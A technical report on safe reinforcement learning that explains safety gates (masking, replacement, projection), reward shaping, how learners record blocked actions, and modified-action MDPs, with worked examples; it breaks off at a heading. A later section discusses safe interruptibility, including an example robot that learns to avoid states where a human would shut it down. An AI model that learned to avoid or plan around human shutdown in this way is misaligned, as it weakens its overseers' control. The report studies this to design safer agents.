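# Matching Decision-Time Action Gates with Training-Time Rewards in Safe Reinforcement Learning

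## The gate, the training reward and what it means for them to agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward from the environment, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Robots, drones and driving systems can learn this way, but a wrong action by one of them can break something or hurt someone. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to exploration, because an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do harm. Even a fully trained agent can make an unsafe choice, since nothing in the method rules it out.

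Engineers can try to keep an agent from taking unsafe actions in two ways. They can place a mechanism between the agent and the environment that checks each action before it is carried out and blocks the unsafe ones, or they can change the training reward so that the agent learns to avoid those actions. The literature calls the checking mechanism a shield, safety filter or safeguard, among other names; this report uses "gate" for all of them. Many systems combine a gate with a changed reward, but the two do not necessarily lead to the same behaviour. An agent can come to rely on its gate and be dangerous without it, or learn to avoid actions that the gate would have allowed.

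### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, where a state s describes the agent's situation, such as a delivery drone's position and the wind. A is the set of actions a. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

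A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

of the rewards along the way. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for roughly 35% of its face value.

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values has an easy job: in each state it picks the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, improves its estimate of Q(s, a) after each step by moving it towards

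r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Each estimate therefore rests on the estimates for the state that follows, and a wrong value at one point spreads backwards to the actions that lead there.

### What a gate checks

A gate takes the state and the proposed action, which the learned policy chooses, and determines the executed action, which reaches the environment. An intervention is a step at which the gate makes these two actions differ. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses the simplest version of a gate, a function of state and action that outputs either 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The safe action set for a state contains the actions that the gate passes unchanged in that state.

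An action can be unsafe even if it causes no immediate harm. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which every available action leads onward to a disaster at the end. A gate has to stop the agent from entering the chain, long before anything visibly goes wrong. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define an action as safe if every state it can lead to lies within the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect gate ensures that every executed action is safe and lets every safe proposal through unchanged, which makes it the most permissive safe gate.

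Gates in use tend to fall short of this. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys gates that verify an action by computing an outer bound on the states it might lead to. As long as its model covers the real system, such a gate never passes an unsafe action. It can, however, produce false blocks, meaning interventions on safe actions. A learned gate offers a weaker guarantee. *FAITH* (2026) trains its gate alongside the policy, and its safety lemma holds for an ideal gate that the learned one only approximates.

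Other gates are designed to allow a small risk. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues favour, an action counts as safe if the agent could still, after taking it, keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps at or below a threshold ε. The rule applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can be several times larger than the threshold, as they illustrate themselves. If the threshold is 0.1 over four steps and an action carries a 0.1 chance of reaching an unsafe state each time the agent takes it, the gate allows that action at every step, because the agent could always act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times runs a total risk of about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

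### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort gates by what happens to an unsafe action, and they find three forms.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If φ(s, a) is the gate's output of 1 or 0, the masked policy is

π_masked(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b|s),

with the sum running over all actions b. Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gate blocks the first. The other two then have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, in the same proportion as before. An agent that works with Q-values picks the highest value among the actions that remain, and Q-learning restricts the maximum in its update to the safe action set of the next state. Strictly speaking a masked agent never triggers an intervention, because it cannot propose anything the gate would stop.

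Masking is convenient when the actions are few and distinct. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every training step, and common algorithms already have versions that accept such a list. But the gate must check every action in advance. Krasowski and colleagues point out that if it can verify only one or two in time, the agent has too few options to learn which action is best. Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, are even harder to mask. Their method for doing so requires the safe action set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions, so it may exclude safe actions that fall outside the box.

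Replacement lets the agent propose any action and substitutes a fallback if the proposal is unsafe. The fallback can be a fixed manoeuvre such as braking or landing, the output of a separate backup controller, or a random draw from the safe action set. Because the fallback need not resemble the proposed action, replacement is the least demanding of the three forms. The gate only has to check one proposal and have one safe alternative.

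Projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposal. The executed action is the a′ that minimises dist(a, a′) among all a′ with φ(s, a′) = 1, where dist measures the distance between actions. That distance is easy to define for motor commands, but there may be no sensible way to define it for a choice between "turn left" and "wait". Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use projection on a small quadrotor drone. Their gate simulates the flight a short way ahead and looks for the smallest correction that still leaves a safe path open. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a mixed design. Its gate makes a fixed number of attempts to find an action near the proposal that it can certify, and hands control to a learned fallback policy if the search fails.

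The form of the gate affects which actions the agent experiences. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe action set, so the agent tries borderline actions far more often than interior ones. A fixed fallback similarly makes the agent repeat the fallback action, whereas random replacement spreads the substitutes evenly. In the quadrotor simulation that Krasowski and colleagues ran, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. That ranking may not generalise far, because their benchmarks are two low-dimensional control tasks and the masking method is subject to the box restriction.

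### The shaped reward

The other place to work on safety is the reward. A shaped reward is the task reward plus extra terms that steer learning, r(s, a) + F, where F may depend on the state, the action and what follows. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) treats the result as a new MDP that differs from the original only in its reward. An agent that trains on a shaped reward therefore estimates the return of the shaped problem, and its Q-values no longer predict how much task reward it will collect.

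For safety the usual extra term is a risk penalty, which grows with the estimated chance or cost of harm. Kushwaha and colleagues write the penalised reward as r(s, a) − λc(s, a), where c is the cost of unsafe behaviour and λ the weight on it. Because returns are sums, the action values of any fixed policy split in the same way:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) − λ Q_cost(s, a).

Here Q_cost is the expected discounted cost from that point on, and the weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost. An intervention penalty instead applies when the gate blocks or changes an action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give the general form of the penalized reward as the reward minus α times a measure of the correction. This measure can be a constant for each intervention or the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.

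A shaping term does not change which action is best if it has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. The contributions of successive steps cancel, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state, so the value of every action in that state shifts by the same amount. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this classical guarantee assumes Φ stays fixed over time. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that arbitrary additions to the reward carry no such guarantee. A safety penalty cannot take this neutral form, because it has to change the order of the action values to make the agent give up an action it would otherwise prefer.

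The gate also acts on the executed action regardless of what the agent has learned, while the penalty affects actions only through learning. An agent that has learned imperfectly, or that meets a state unlike any in its training, may therefore still choose an action the penalty is meant to discourage.

### Four ways to place the gate

A gate can be present while the agent learns, while it works, at both times or at neither.

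When the gate is on during both training and deployment, the agent learns in a filtered environment, where every proposed action first passes through the gate. Oh and colleagues define this environment by evaluating the original rewards and transition probabilities at the executed action. If φ(s, a) is now the action the gate outputs, the filtered reward is r(s, φ(s, a)), and the next state also depends on φ(s, a). The agent may propose any action, and the gate is part of its environment. *FAITH* uses this setup with no safety term in the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* pairs each finished policy with the same gate it used in training and calls this pairing critical to the method.

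Adding a gate only at deployment is simpler because it can be applied to an existing policy, but that policy was trained without the gate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a typical problem called chattering, in which the controller repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit, the gate blocks them, and the machine moves back and forth inefficiently.

A gate used only in training protects the equipment during risky exploration, and some researchers try to phase it out as the agent improves. The danger is gate dependence, where the policy is safe only while the gate stays on. This can happen because the gate always catches the agent's worst proposals, so the agent may never experience their consequences.

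With no gate at either time, safety depends on the reward or some other change to the learning objective. Krasowski and colleagues list several ways a reward can fail: the designer overlooks a detail that the agent then exploits, the trained agent meets unfamiliar states, or the agent learns to act safely but neglects the task.

### Three tests of agreement

Gate and training reward agree, in the sense that matters for deployment, if the trained agent passes three tests:

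1. The policy proposes only actions that the gate passes.
2. The policy does not avoid passed actions that would earn more task reward over the long run.
3. The values the agent has learned match the return it obtains with the deployed gate in place, counting rewards in the same way on both sides.

A policy that proposes blocked actions may do no harm while the gate works. Oh and colleagues judge only the executed actions, so a policy can be optimal by their standard and still propose something unsafe at every step. The test for agreement is stricter because the proposed action is executed if the gate's model is wrong about a state or if someone has switched the gate off.

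A policy is timid if it avoids actions that the gate would allow and that would earn more reward. An agent that never leaves its starting point can be useless even if it never proposes an action the gate would block. Timidity is easy to confuse with the effect of a restrictive gate. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone had to deliver a package among buildings while wind sometimes pushed it off course. Gates with risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 left a path between the buildings open, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no gate. A gate with a threshold of zero closed that path, so the agent went the long way round and its final reward was lower. Taking the long way would have been timid only under the looser gates, which allowed the shorter path.

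Mismatched values can make an agent overrate or underrate an action. Suppose a drone learns without a gate that a narrow corridor is a quick way home, and the deployed gate then stops it at the entrance. The drone still assigns a high value to flying to the corridor, even though it can't get through. Now suppose instead that it crashed in the corridor during training and learned a low value, while the deployed gate would steer it through unharmed. The drone then avoids a route that would be safe. An agent can still choose well if its values are off by the same amount for every action in a state, because the order of the actions stays the same. Errors that affect only some actions can change that order, and interventions are a natural source of such errors because they directly affect only the blocked actions.

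### A choice between three routes

Suppose an agent chooses once among a shortcut, a road and waiting, and then the episode ends. The gate blocks any action with a crash probability above 0.01, one of the two risk thresholds in the grid-world demonstration in *Easy-to-Use Shielding*. During training, a crash carries a penalty of 500. There is no later reward to discount, so each action's value is its reward minus 500 times its crash probability.

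| Action | Reward | Crash probability | Gate | Value to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.02 | blocks | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Road | 6 | 0.001 | passes | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Waiting | 1 | 0 | passes | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The gate and the learner use the same crash probabilities here. The gate compares each probability with a fixed limit and ignores the reward, so making the shortcut worth 1,000 would not change the result. The learner weighs the probability against the reward, using a penalty of 500 per crash and no fixed limit.

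## What the learner records when its action is replaced

In the example of the three routes, the learner had a crash probability for the shortcut. A learner that trains with its gate on cannot estimate that probability from experience, because the gate never lets it take the shortcut. When it proposes the shortcut, the gate sends it down another route, and it receives a reward. It must then record that reward under either the route it proposed or the route it took, and this choice affects what it proposes next time.

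### The possible records

Learning algorithms use transitions, which are tuples (s, a, r, s′) of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning can discard each transition after using it once. Many newer algorithms keep a large store of transitions and learn from each one repeatedly, so a misleading transition can keep harming learning long after the step it came from.

After an intervention there are two actions that could go into the tuple. Let a be the proposed action and ā the executed one. The reward r and the next state s′ both result from ā. The designer has these options:

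- Store the proposed action with the outcome of its replacement: (s, a, r, s′).
- Store the executed action: (s, ā, r, s′).
- Store both (s, a, r, s′) and (s, ā, r, s′), which gives two updates for one step.
- Store both but punish the proposal: (s, a, r⁻, s′) and (s, ā, r, s′), where r⁻ is a negative reward that did not come from the environment.

The tuple with ā is a correct record of the original environment, where ā leads to r and s′. The tuple with a and the unchanged reward would be false there, but it is a correct record of the filtered environment, where proposing a leads to r and s′. An algorithm can learn from either, but problems arise when it stores one kind of record and then chooses actions as if it had stored the other.

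### Masking before the choice and correcting after it

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed placing the gate either in front of the agent, where it masks actions, or behind the agent, where it corrects the chosen action if necessary.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second. The gate therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Masking removes "open" from the agent's list of actions above that level, so a and ā are always the same and the learner's record is unambiguous.

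The question of what to record arises when an action is corrected after the agent has chosen it. In their scheme, the agent always updates the executed action with the reward it received, and they describe two ways to treat the blocked proposal. The agent can assign it a punishment, and so learn that the action is unsafe without ever causing harm, or it can credit the proposal with the same reward as the replacement.

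They argue that the gate has to stay on after training in both cases. If a proposed action receives the reward its replacement earned, an optimal policy may well contain unsafe proposals, because the gate turns each of them into a safe action and the agent never has to learn to avoid them. Punishing unsafe proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the gate executes the first safe one. If a list has three actions and all are unsafe, the agent can make four updates from a single step, one for each blocked action and one for the action the gate chose instead. They tested this in a grid world of 15 by 9 cells, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. The agent with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best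 path, while agents that submitted a single action or received punishments settled on worse ones.

This result is weak evidence for sharing the reward, because the ranking also changes which action the gate substitutes. Given a ranked list, the gate often substitutes the agent's own second or third choice, but when the agent proposes a single action and it is unsafe, the gate substitutes an arbitrary fixed one. Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite about punishment in their pendulum and quadrotor benchmark, where training improved when they subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the gate intervened.

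An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs will also converge with the gate in place if two conditions hold, because the gate and the environment then form an ordinary MDP together. The gate must pick its substitutes by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities, and the learner must be able to observe the gate's internal state as well as the environment. The second condition matters in the water tank because the gate tracks when the valve last moved, so at 50 litres it may block "close" at one moment and allow it two seconds later. An agent that observes only the water level would get different results from the same proposal in what looks like the same state.

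The later overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which shares two authors with the 2017 paper, gives simpler advice. It warns that overwriting actions can break the link between an action and its reward, and it recommends tying the reward to the action the gate outputs. The learner would then store (s, ā, r, s′) and record no reward for the blocked action.

### Working through the three routes

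The three-route example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the learner already has the right values for the road (5.5) and for waiting (1), but its estimate for the shortcut starts at 8. It always proposes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the credited action's estimate halfway towards the reward. For simplicity, the reward is always the average, including the crash penalty.

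If the gate substitutes the road and the learner credits the reward to the shortcut, the estimate for the shortcut falls from 8 to 6.75, then to 6.125, and continues towards 5.5. In the limit, the shortcut and the road are tied, so the learner is indifferent between a route the gate blocks and one it allows. But because the estimate approaches 5.5 from above, a learner that always chooses the action with the highest estimate will keep proposing the shortcut. This is harmless while the gate is on, but the learner would take the shortcut if someone removed the gate.

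If the gate substitutes waiting, the first update lowers the shortcut's value from 8 to 4.5. This is already below the road's value, so the learner switches to the road. Any further exploratory proposals of the shortcut lower its value to 1. The learner now proposes the best permitted route and values it correctly, which satisfies all three tests of agreement. It learned to avoid the shortcut because the fallback was poor, which it had no reason to do when the fallback was good.

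If the learner instead credits only the executed action, each proposal of the shortcut updates the estimate for the road or for waiting, and the estimate for the shortcut stays at 8. The learner therefore keeps proposing the shortcut forever. With the road as the fallback, it earns 5.5 each time instead of the 8 it estimates. With waiting as the fallback, it earns 1 each time, even though it correctly estimates the road at 5.5. Random exploration doesn't help, because trying the road only confirms the estimate of 5.5, which is still lower than 8.

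The outcome depends on the initial estimate. If the shortcut's estimate had started at 5, the learner would have proposed the road from the beginning. Designers sometimes set all starting values high to encourage exploration. With this record, doing so would make every blocked action permanently attractive.

If the learner stores both tuples with the same reward, the shortcut ends up with the same value as when only the proposal is credited, and the learner also gets extra updates to its value for the substitute. None of these ways of recording gives the shortcut its true value of 0, because no stored transition contains a crash.

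The uncorrected 8 can also distort earlier decisions. Suppose one turn at a junction leads to the three routes and another is worth a guaranteed 6. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the turn itself, Q-learning values the first turn at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent always takes that turn because 7.2 is more than 6, but the most it can earn there is 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, address this problem for continuous actions. They point out that Q-values learned from safe actions may be wrong for all other actions, so an unsafe action may well have the highest value. They therefore pick the safe action with the highest Q-value, and prove that the resulting policy is the best safe one if the Q-values are accurate for the safe actions. Q-learning's update needs the same restriction. The related algorithm SARSA needs no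 change because its update uses the action the agent actually takes next.

Crediting the executed action therefore works if the agent also chooses only among actions that the gate would pass. This amounts to masking, so it gives up the main convenience of replacement, which is that the gate has to check only one proposal.

### Projection and action aliasing

For continuous actions, projection is a common choice. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

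ā = Φ(s, a) = argmin ½‖a′ − a‖²,

where the minimum runs over all actions a′ in the safe action set. They assume that the set is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, so that every unsafe proposal has exactly one nearest safe action.

Gros and colleagues point out that the nearest safe action is not necessarily a good one. Suppose a motor accepts commands from 0 to 10 and the gate allows only those up to 3. A command of 5 would be worth 10 without the gate, a command of 3 is worth 2, and a command of 1 is worth 6. Projection replaces 5 with 3, so the agent gets 2 when a command of 1 would have given it 6.

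Projection also causes action aliasing, where different proposals become the same executed action. With the limit at 3, the commands 4, 7 and 10 all become 3 and lead to the same reward and next state. When an action has two components, such as the thrusts of two rotors, all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to an edge of the safe action set are projected to the same point on that edge. All proposals in a wedge outside a corner are projected to that corner. The tie between the shortcut and the road was a discrete case of action aliasing.

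Aliasing is a bigger problem for continuous actions because most algorithms that handle them improve the policy by following slopes. These are usually actor-critic algorithms, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of its value. If the policy is deterministic, so that it gives a single action in each state, the update follows the gradient

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇Q(s, a)].

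J is the expected return. The first factor is how the action changes with the policy's parameters, and the second is the slope of the critic with respect to the action. If a slightly smaller motor command has a higher value, the parameters shift toward producing it. If the slope is zero, the parameters don't change.

### A gate in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to combine projection with such an algorithm. One treats the gate as part of the environment, which gives the filtered environment described earlier, so the critic assigns values to proposed actions. The other makes the gate the last layer of the policy, so the critic assigns values to executed actions. Aliasing causes problems in both, but in different places.

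If the motor's limit is still 3 but the value of an executed command ā is now −(ā − 1)², the best command is 1. With the gate in the environment, a policy that proposes 2.5 learns to lower its command towards 1, because the slope there is −3. A policy that proposes 5 has its command replaced by 3 and gets a value of −4. It would get the same value from proposing 4.9 or 5.1, so the critic is flat there and the policy stays at 5 because it has no slope to follow.

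Markgraf and colleagues prove that an exact critic must be flat in this way outside the safe action set. They illustrate the effect on a quadrotor with its state held fixed. Without a gate, 50 policy updates brought the action to the optimum, which was safe. With the gate in the environment, the proposals never entered the safe action set, and even after projection they would not have reached the optimum.

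If the gate is part of the policy, the critic is no longer flat at the relevant point. The executed command is 3, where the slope is −4 and correctly points towards smaller commands. To use that slope, however, the algorithm has to know how the executed command responds to the proposed one. By the chain rule,

∇π_safe(s) = ∇Φ(s, a) · ∇π(s),

and the derivative of Φ at 5 is zero, because moving the proposal from 5 to 4.9 still produces 3. The product is zero, and the policy is stuck again.

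With two action components the derivative of Φ is a 2 × 2 matrix, called the Jacobian. If the gate limits only the first component and the proposal exceeds that limit, the matrix is

[0 0]
[0 1]

Only changes to the second component affect the executed action. The matrix is rank-deficient because it has rank 1, and full information would need rank 2. If both components exceed their limits, the proposal is mapped to a corner of the allowed region and every entry in the matrix is zero.

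Gros and colleagues derived the general form of this matrix. For constraints with straight edges it is NNᵀ, where the columns of N are orthonormal and span the directions along the edge. They also showed that a deterministic policy gradient estimate is biased if it omits the matrix. Including the matrix still gives the learner no gradient pointing back into the safe action set. The correct gradient in that direction is zero, because a small change to the proposal does not move the executed action.

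### Where the two set-ups are equivalent

The only difference between the two set-ups is whether the gate's projection counts as part of the policy or as part of the environment. In both, the policy proposes an action, the gate projects it, and the environment responds. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both have the same optimal value function, so the gate's placement makes no difference in principle to the best achievable return. Any behaviour possible in one is also possible in the other, since every safe action can be reached by proposing it.

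The theorem is about returns, so it doesn't settle the first test of agreement, which concerns proposals. It also describes optimal policies, and the paper acknowledges that algorithms rarely find these in continuous problems.

A stronger result holds for some algorithms with stochastic policies, which draw each action from a probability distribution. Projection makes that distribution awkward. All the probability outside the safe action set piles up on its edge, and there is generally no formula for the result. Gros and colleagues found a way around this, which Markgraf and colleagues adopt:

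∇J = E[Ψ(s, ā) · ∇log π(a|s)].

Ψ measures how good the executed action ā was, while the logarithm uses the probability of the proposed action a. The learner therefore needs to record a. If it stored only ā, it would compute the probability of an action that the policy didn't draw. The advice to credit the executed action suits Q-learning with a restricted choice, but following it here would be a mistake if it led the designer to discard the proposal.

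Some of these algorithms, including one called A2C, have a critic that estimates only the value v(s) of a state. They judge an action by comparing what happened with what the critic predicted, using terms of the form

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s).

Neither a nor ā appears in this expression, so it is the same wherever the gate is. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting parameters, the two set-ups then produce identical updates at every step. Their proof covers algorithms that follow directly from the policy gradient formula, but not popular methods with further modifications, such as PPO and SAC.

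### What happened in the experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested A2C and TD3 (an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy) on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to stabilise a pendulum or a quadrotor. In the third, a point robot had to reach a goal on a map with three obstacles, at least one of which was always between the start and the goal. In the fourth, the agent controlled a building's battery and heat pump and had to balance electricity costs against a comfortable temperature. They trained each version seven times and evaluated every run on ten random seeds.

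The table gives the average returns for TD3, and values closer to zero are better. The last column shows the best result from two modifications to the policy update.

| Task | Gate in the environment | Gate in the policy | Gate in the policy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

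Without modifications, the gate did better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the difference was small compared with the spread between runs. The spread was also wide on the harder tasks, with standard deviations of 20 and 23 for the two obstacle results, so the size of the gap there is uncertain. Several runs with the gate in the policy failed to converge. The theory may explain the difference. A critic is flat outside the safe action set only if it is accurate, and a neural network's errors can leave some slope for the policy to follow. The zeros in the Jacobian come from the projection itself, so they affect every update however accurate the critic is.

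For A2C, the two set-ups gave identical averages on all four tasks, as the proof requires. On the pendulum, for example, both had a return of −177.09 and an average of 170.03 interventions.

The intervention counts show that return is a poor measure of whether an agent proposes safe actions. With TD3 and the gate in the environment, the pendulum agent triggered an average of 0.01 interventions, so its proposals were almost always safe. The same setup triggered about 194 on the quadrotor. With the gate in the policy, the quadrotor average was 199.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which suggests that episodes lasted 200 steps and that the gate corrected almost every action. An agent corrected that often hasn't learned to stay within the safe action set, and its return depends on the gate.

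If the gate is part of the environment, the usual remedy for aliasing is a reward penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the gate is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the missing rank of the Jacobian, so the two modifications have to change the policy update directly. The first adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy loss, which pulls unsafe proposals only to the edge of the safe action set. The second, which is new in the paper, trains another critic to predict future corrections and adds its gradient to the update, which can move proposals into the interior of the set.

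The second critic gave better returns on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where good actions tend to lie inside the safe action set. The distance term was better among the obstacles, where the best safe action is usually on the edge. On each task, at least one of the two matched or outperformed TD3 in the filtered environment with a reward penalty. The figures in the last column somewhat overstate performance, since each is the best result across two methods and four weights. Training the modified versions, which differentiate through the projection, also took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long as training with the gate left in the environment.

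## Whether the learner ignores the gate or plans around it

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show how interventions can distort what an agent learns. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half of the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. As a one-off choice, going outside is worth 1 to a robot that ignores the shutdowns and 0.5 to a robot that takes them into account. The first robot goes outside, which is what the owner wants because the boxes there matter most. The second stays inside and sorts, since 0.5 is less than 0.6.

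In a multi-step task, an agent also has to estimate the value of reaching a state where the gate may intervene. The learning rule determines whether that estimate accounts for the intervention.

### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one part to the usual description of a task. Their modified-action MDP is

(S, A, P_S, P_A, r, γ),

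where P_S gives the transition probabilities and P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the agent's policy is π. With no gate, P_A(a | π, s) is simply π(a|s). With a masking gate, it is the rescaled policy from the first section. With a gate that replaces every unsafe action by braking, P_A gives braking its own probability under the policy plus the probability of all the unsafe actions.

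P_A takes the whole policy as input, so the gate's decision in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. P_A can therefore represent a supervisor who tests an agent in simulation before letting it act. It can also represent unintended changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer responds to some commands.

A modified-action MDP has two policies that could count as optimal. One earns the most reward in the underlying MDP, where every proposed action is executed. The other earns the most when P_A determines the executed action. In an ordinary MDP these are the same policy, and all standard algorithms optimize for it. With a gate, the two policies can differ, and algorithms can differ in which one they optimize for.

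### Four learning rules

Langlois and Everitt compare four learners. Three of them keep a table of Q-values and credit the executed action ā. After ā leads to reward r and next state s′, they move Q(s, ā) towards a target, and their updates differ only in that target.

| Learner | Target for Q(s, ā) | Next action used in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | the one with the highest value, even if the gate blocks it |
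| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | a fresh draw from the agent's policy π |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, ā′) | the action executed in s′, drawn from P_A |

P_A appears nowhere in the target for Q-learning. The gate influences which entries of the table the learner updates, but it has no effect on the values they move towards, because (s, ā, r, s′) is a true record of the original environment. Once the updates settle, the table satisfies

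Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

which is the equation for the optimal values of the MDP without a gate. The learner then proposes the best actions for a world in which nothing will stop it. Masked Q-learning, which takes the maximum only over the safe action set, instead learns values that hold with the gate on.

SARSA uses the agent's next action in place of the maximum. With a gate, that could mean either the action the agent's policy picks or the one the gate executes. Virtual Sarsa draws the action from the agent's policy, even though the gate may execute a different one. As training goes on, the policy becomes greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest Q-value. The target is then the same as in Q-learning, and the learner ends up with the same gate-free policy.

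Empirical Sarsa updates its Q-values using the executed action, which is either the agent's proposal or the gate's replacement. The value of reaching a state therefore accounts for any intervention the gate will make there. But the learner still chooses its current action as if the gate will allow it, because it compares Q-values, and Q(s, a) is the value of executing a, not of proposing it.

Evolution strategies work without a table. They try out many variants of a policy, measure the total reward each one collects, and shift towards the variants that did well. Their objective is the policy π with the highest expected return

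E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π].

These rewards come from executed actions, so every effect of the gate on the return counts, whether it occurs now or later.

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved part of this for interruptions, in which a fixed substitute policy temporarily takes over from the agent's own. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though no interruption will ever happen again. Q-learning has this property and ordinary SARSA does not. Their counterexample for SARSA has two states and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8, or move to the second for 1 per step, which is worth 2. Interruptions happen only in the second state, and the agent gets no reward for a step when it is interrupted. If the probability of interruption is at least one half, moving is worth less than 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay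 in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong make SARSA safely interruptible by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, a rule that Langlois and Everitt later call Virtual Sarsa.

### When the learners converge

The convergence proofs for the three table-based learners assume finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The step size for each table entry must shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/n after n updates, and both versions of SARSA need a policy that becomes greedy over time.

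Empirical Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the gate changes one particular action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. While the probability is lower, that action is worth more than 2 and is the best one available. Once the policy always chooses it, the gate changes it and its value falls to −0.8, while another action is worth 2, so no greedy policy is consistent with its own action values.

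All three proofs also require the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and a visit counts only if the action is executed. Without a gate, an agent can usually meet this condition with an ε-greedy rule, which acts at random a small fraction ε of the time. Langlois and Everitt point out that ε-greedy no longer guarantees enough visits once something modifies the actions. If a gate always blocks an action in some state, the agent never visits that state-action pair, as with the shortcut whose estimate stayed at 8. Q-learning still ignores such a gate, but the policy it learns depends on an initial estimate that is never updated, and may be far from the best gate-free policy.

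Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting some interruptions fail. An interruption that is due takes place with probability θ, which starts below 1 and rises towards 1. One schedule that satisfies their theorem sets θ = 1 − c′/√n and the exploration rate ε = c/√n, where n counts the visits to a state. Suppose both constants are 1, there are four actions, and the substitute policy never picks the blocked one. If the agent tries the blocked action only when exploring, it carries out that action with probability 1/(4n) on the nth visit, or three to four times on average over the first million visits. If the agent rates the blocked action highest, that happens about 2,000 times.

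*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up on groups of agents, repeats that Q-learning is safely interruptible only under conditions on exploration. An occasional failure may be acceptable for an emergency stop during routine work, but each failure of a gate that prevents crashes may be a crash. A gate that never fails, however, rules out visits that the theorem needs, so a designer who wants correct gate-free values has to get the missing outcomes another way, such as from a simulator.

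### An experiment with a supervisor

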